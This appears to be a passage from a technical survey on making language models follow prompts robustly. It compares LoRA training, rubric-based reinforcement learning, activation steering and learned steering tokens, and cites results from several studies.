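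Seleznyov and colleagues also tested a simpler use of LoRA in their comparison of eight models. They trained each model on examples in varied formats and measured it against the same two-example baseline as the other remedies. Training raised accuracy well above that of the prompting and decoding methods, but it significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across formats in only one model. The spread grew in another model, and the difference was not significant in the remaining six. Batch calibration, by comparison, reduced the spread in six models.

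Testing on new combinations of familiar separators, casing and spacing made little difference to these results. The subject of the training data mattered far more. When Seleznyov and colleagues trained on an outside dataset instead of the test tasks, the models were less accurate than the original models given two examples. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from learning the tasks rather than learning to ignore the format.

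Sadrieh and Štefánik found larger improvements in the worst case when they compared training on many templates with training on one, but they used small base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The other study used models that were already instruction-tuned, and its prompts contained examples in the same format as the question, so varied training probably had less room to improve the results.

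*Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) studied models that label table columns by type. LoRA training on one template greatly improved results with that template, but the models remained sensitive to rewording. One of the test templates was the short instruction "Pick the column's class."

### Training on many constraints

Fine-tuning can also prepare models for prompts with many instructions. Kutomanov describes RECAST, a training set built on the observation that models struggle with more than ten explicit requirements, while the examples in existing datasets contain at most ten. RECAST uses much larger sets of constraints taken from real prompts, and fine-tuning on it improved how well models followed complex instructions. This is the same principle as training on the templates that users will send, applied to the number of instructions.

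AdvancedIF, which introduced the benchmark of expert-written conversations, used reinforcement learning instead. The model received a reward for satisfying every criterion in the list, or rubric, attached to a request. Kutomanov reports that this raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points. Like Chang and colleagues' training on steering error, the method optimises control directly instead of relying on improvements in general ability.

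Because one failed criterion fails the whole answer, a small improvement on each criterion is enough to produce a gain of this size. For example, if a request has ten independent criteria, the share of perfect answers rises from 50% to 56.7% when the model satisfies each criterion 94.5% of the time instead of 93.3%. The all-or-nothing reward also gives the model little guidance on requests that it almost never satisfies in full, because an answer that meets 19 of 20 criteria gets the same reward as one that meets none.

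Neither result shows that the models became more consistent when the same request was reworded or laid out differently. A model could satisfy more criteria on average while its performance still depended as much as before on how a user wrote them. A natural next experiment would combine the two kinds of training, using many constraints and several versions of each prompt.

### Adding a vector to the activations

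The simplest method of activation steering, called difference of means, collects texts that show a quality, such as formality, and texts that lack it. It then subtracts the model's average activation for the second group from that for the first:

```
v = average activation with the quality − average activation without it

steered activation = original activation + α × v
```

Activation steering adds αv to the model's activations at a chosen layer for every token the model generates. The number α sets the strength of the effect. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (3, 1) for formal texts and (1, 2) for informal ones, then v is the difference, (2, −1). With α at 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5).

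If α is too small, the output doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) mapped the range in between. They tried to steer three models with at most 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, using the same 50 prompts for each concept. They tested 45 strengths of the difference-of-means vector and 18 of a vector obtained by training a classifier to tell the two groups of texts apart, which produced about 1.4 million outputs. A judge model marked an output as successful if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83).

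| Model, difference of means | Surface features, such as emojis or capitals | Discourse, such as asking a question or giving a warning | Persona, topic or overall framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

These success rates are averages over all the strengths, including many that were bound to be too weak or too strong, so a developer who tunes α would do better. The comparison between columns is more informative, and it shows that surface features were the hardest to steer in every model. The classifier-based vectors showed the same pattern. This seriously limits the use of steering to control the format of an answer, although many of these requests are easy to state in a prompt.

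A steering strength (α) that works for one model, concept or method is a poor guide to what another needs. For some concepts, steering went from having no effect to producing incoherent text within a narrow range of α, while others had a wide usable range. In two of the models, classifier-based vectors needed strengths about 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors did.

### How the prompt affects a vector

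Fan and colleagues found that results varied between prompts, but less than between concepts. Their 50 prompts were different requests, not versions of one request, so the study measured how well a vector works across tasks and does not show that activation steering is robust to prompt format. A test of that would apply the same vector to the same request written as prose, a list and a table.

Steering vectors also vary with the prompts used to make them. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) made vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt and tested them on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Vectors made from different prompt types for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions, but they worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

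Two steering vectors can point in different directions and still have the same effect on a behaviour, because only part of each vector may affect it. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but they have the same effect if the behaviour depends only on the first number. The second and third numbers might reflect the wording of the prompts that produced the vectors.

Even when average effects are similar, the effect of steering can vary widely between individual questions. Braun notes earlier findings that steering often has little effect on some samples and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the individual training examples pointed in similar directions, and where the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated. Both can be checked before a vector is used. Braun concludes that steering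 fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour, a problem that making the vector with a different prompt would not fix.

Braun also cites evidence that steering vectors generalise poorly to prompts that differ from those used to make them. However, in the study of reasoning problems mentioned earlier, the overall benefit of steering a small Llama model persisted when the prompts were reworded.

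Activation steering might have an advantage in long conversations. An instruction gets farther from the newest tokens as the conversation grows, while software adds the steering vector again at every new token. But a long context also changes the activations the vector is added to, so the right strength might change too. Fan and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts and did not vary prompt length, so their results don't show whether steering has this advantage.

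### Predicting whether steering will work

Because the right steering strength varies so much, Fan and colleagues tried to predict the result of steering before the model finished its answer. Their program generates up to six tokens with the steering vector applied, then runs the model on the same tokens without it. It compares the activations from the two runs to predict whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong.

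For difference-of-means vectors, the predictions had an average F1 score across the three outcomes of about 0.8 (1 is perfect) on new pairings of concepts and prompts seen in training, and about 0.72 on concepts left out of training. The program recognised 87% to 93% of the cases where steering was too strong. It was worst at recognising success, and misclassified 20% to 37% of successful cases as too weak. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens of the answer.

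The predictions reduce the computation needed to find a good steering strength. By trying up to 20 of the most promising strengths for each prompt, Fan and colleagues found a successful output in about 98% of the cases where an exhaustive search found one, while generating about 11% as many tokens. But a judge model still had to check the answers, and the search counted as successful if any answer passed. This resembles best-of-N sampling, so prompting should also get several attempts in a fair comparison.

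### Comparison with prompting

SteerEval (Xu et al.) compared activation steering directly with prompting, but with only one output per question. The table shows the combined scores for Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 4, for some of the requests. RePS trains the steering vector on pairs of answers instead of subtracting averages.

| Request | Prompt, no examples | Prompt, three examples | Difference of means | RePS |
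|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language features, general | 2.72 | 2.60 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Language features, exact wording | 3.21 | 3.19 | 0.14 | 2.00 |
| Personality, manner of expression | 3.21 | 3.27 | 3.10 | 3.48 |
| Personality, exact wording | 3.17 | 3.47 | 0.05 | 2.12 |
| Average over all requests | 3.10 | 3.12 | 1.98 | 2.56 |

Prompting was better overall, but activation steering did better on some broader requests. Vectors seem best suited to general qualities that affect a whole answer. They are weaker with exact wording, perhaps because a prompt can name the required word, while a vector built from averages mixes it with everything else that distinguishes the two groups of texts. This agrees with the low success rates for surface features in the study by Fan and colleagues.

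The comparison used one wording of the steering prompt per condition, so it measures how well each method works but not how consistently. A steering vector removes one source of variation because the user no longer has to phrase the request for formality or enthusiasm, but the layout of the user's question can still affect the answer.

### Learned steering tokens

A steering token is a learned vector placed in the prompt like an ordinary token. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained steering tokens to stand for instructions such as "answer in French". Training adjusts only the token's vector and leaves the model's parameters fixed. The aim is for the model to respond to a question followed by the token as it would to the same question followed by the written instruction. Training uses ten wordings of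 each instruction so that the token does not depend on any one of them.

They also trained a linking token that works like "and" to combine instructions. They tested 15 constraints on language, length, letter case and number of sentences, all of which a program could check. The table gives the perfect-response rate for Qwen3-8B on combinations that the linking token had not been trained on. The last column shows the spread between different orders of the same three constraints, averaged over the combinations.

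| Method | Two constraints | Three constraints | Spread over orders, three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% | 18.1 points |
| Steering tokens | 76.9% | 59.5% | 25.5 points |
| Tokens and written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% | 15.2 points |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 44.8% | 17.6% | Not reported |
| Activation steering | 0.5% | 0.1% | Not reported |

Steering tokens were more accurate than written instructions but more sensitive to order. Using both gave the best result with three constraints and the smallest spread. Another table in the paper gives somewhat lower spreads, with the same ranking of methods.

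The combined method beat written instructions in all seven models in the main comparison, and for three constraints the gains ranged from 2.4 to 12.7 points. However, it states each constraint twice, once as a token and once in words. Epstein and colleagues found that repeating written instructions can improve compliance by itself, and none of the baselines repeated them. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain comes from the learned tokens.

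Activation steering failed almost completely, and its outputs scored close to the minimum for quality. It is least suited to constraints like exact word counts and letter case, so this result is weak evidence about how well it controls tone or personality. Radevski and colleagues also note earlier work in which steering vectors improved compliance when the prompt already contained the instruction. A developer with access to the activations could therefore use a vector to reinforce a written instruction rather than replace it.

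The largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, satisfied all three constraints 69.2% of the time with the combined method, and the spread between orders fell to 6.2 points. When Radevski and colleagues added a fourth constraint, that the answer be in JSON, results from tokens alone became unstable across orders, while results from tokens with written instructions were more stable.
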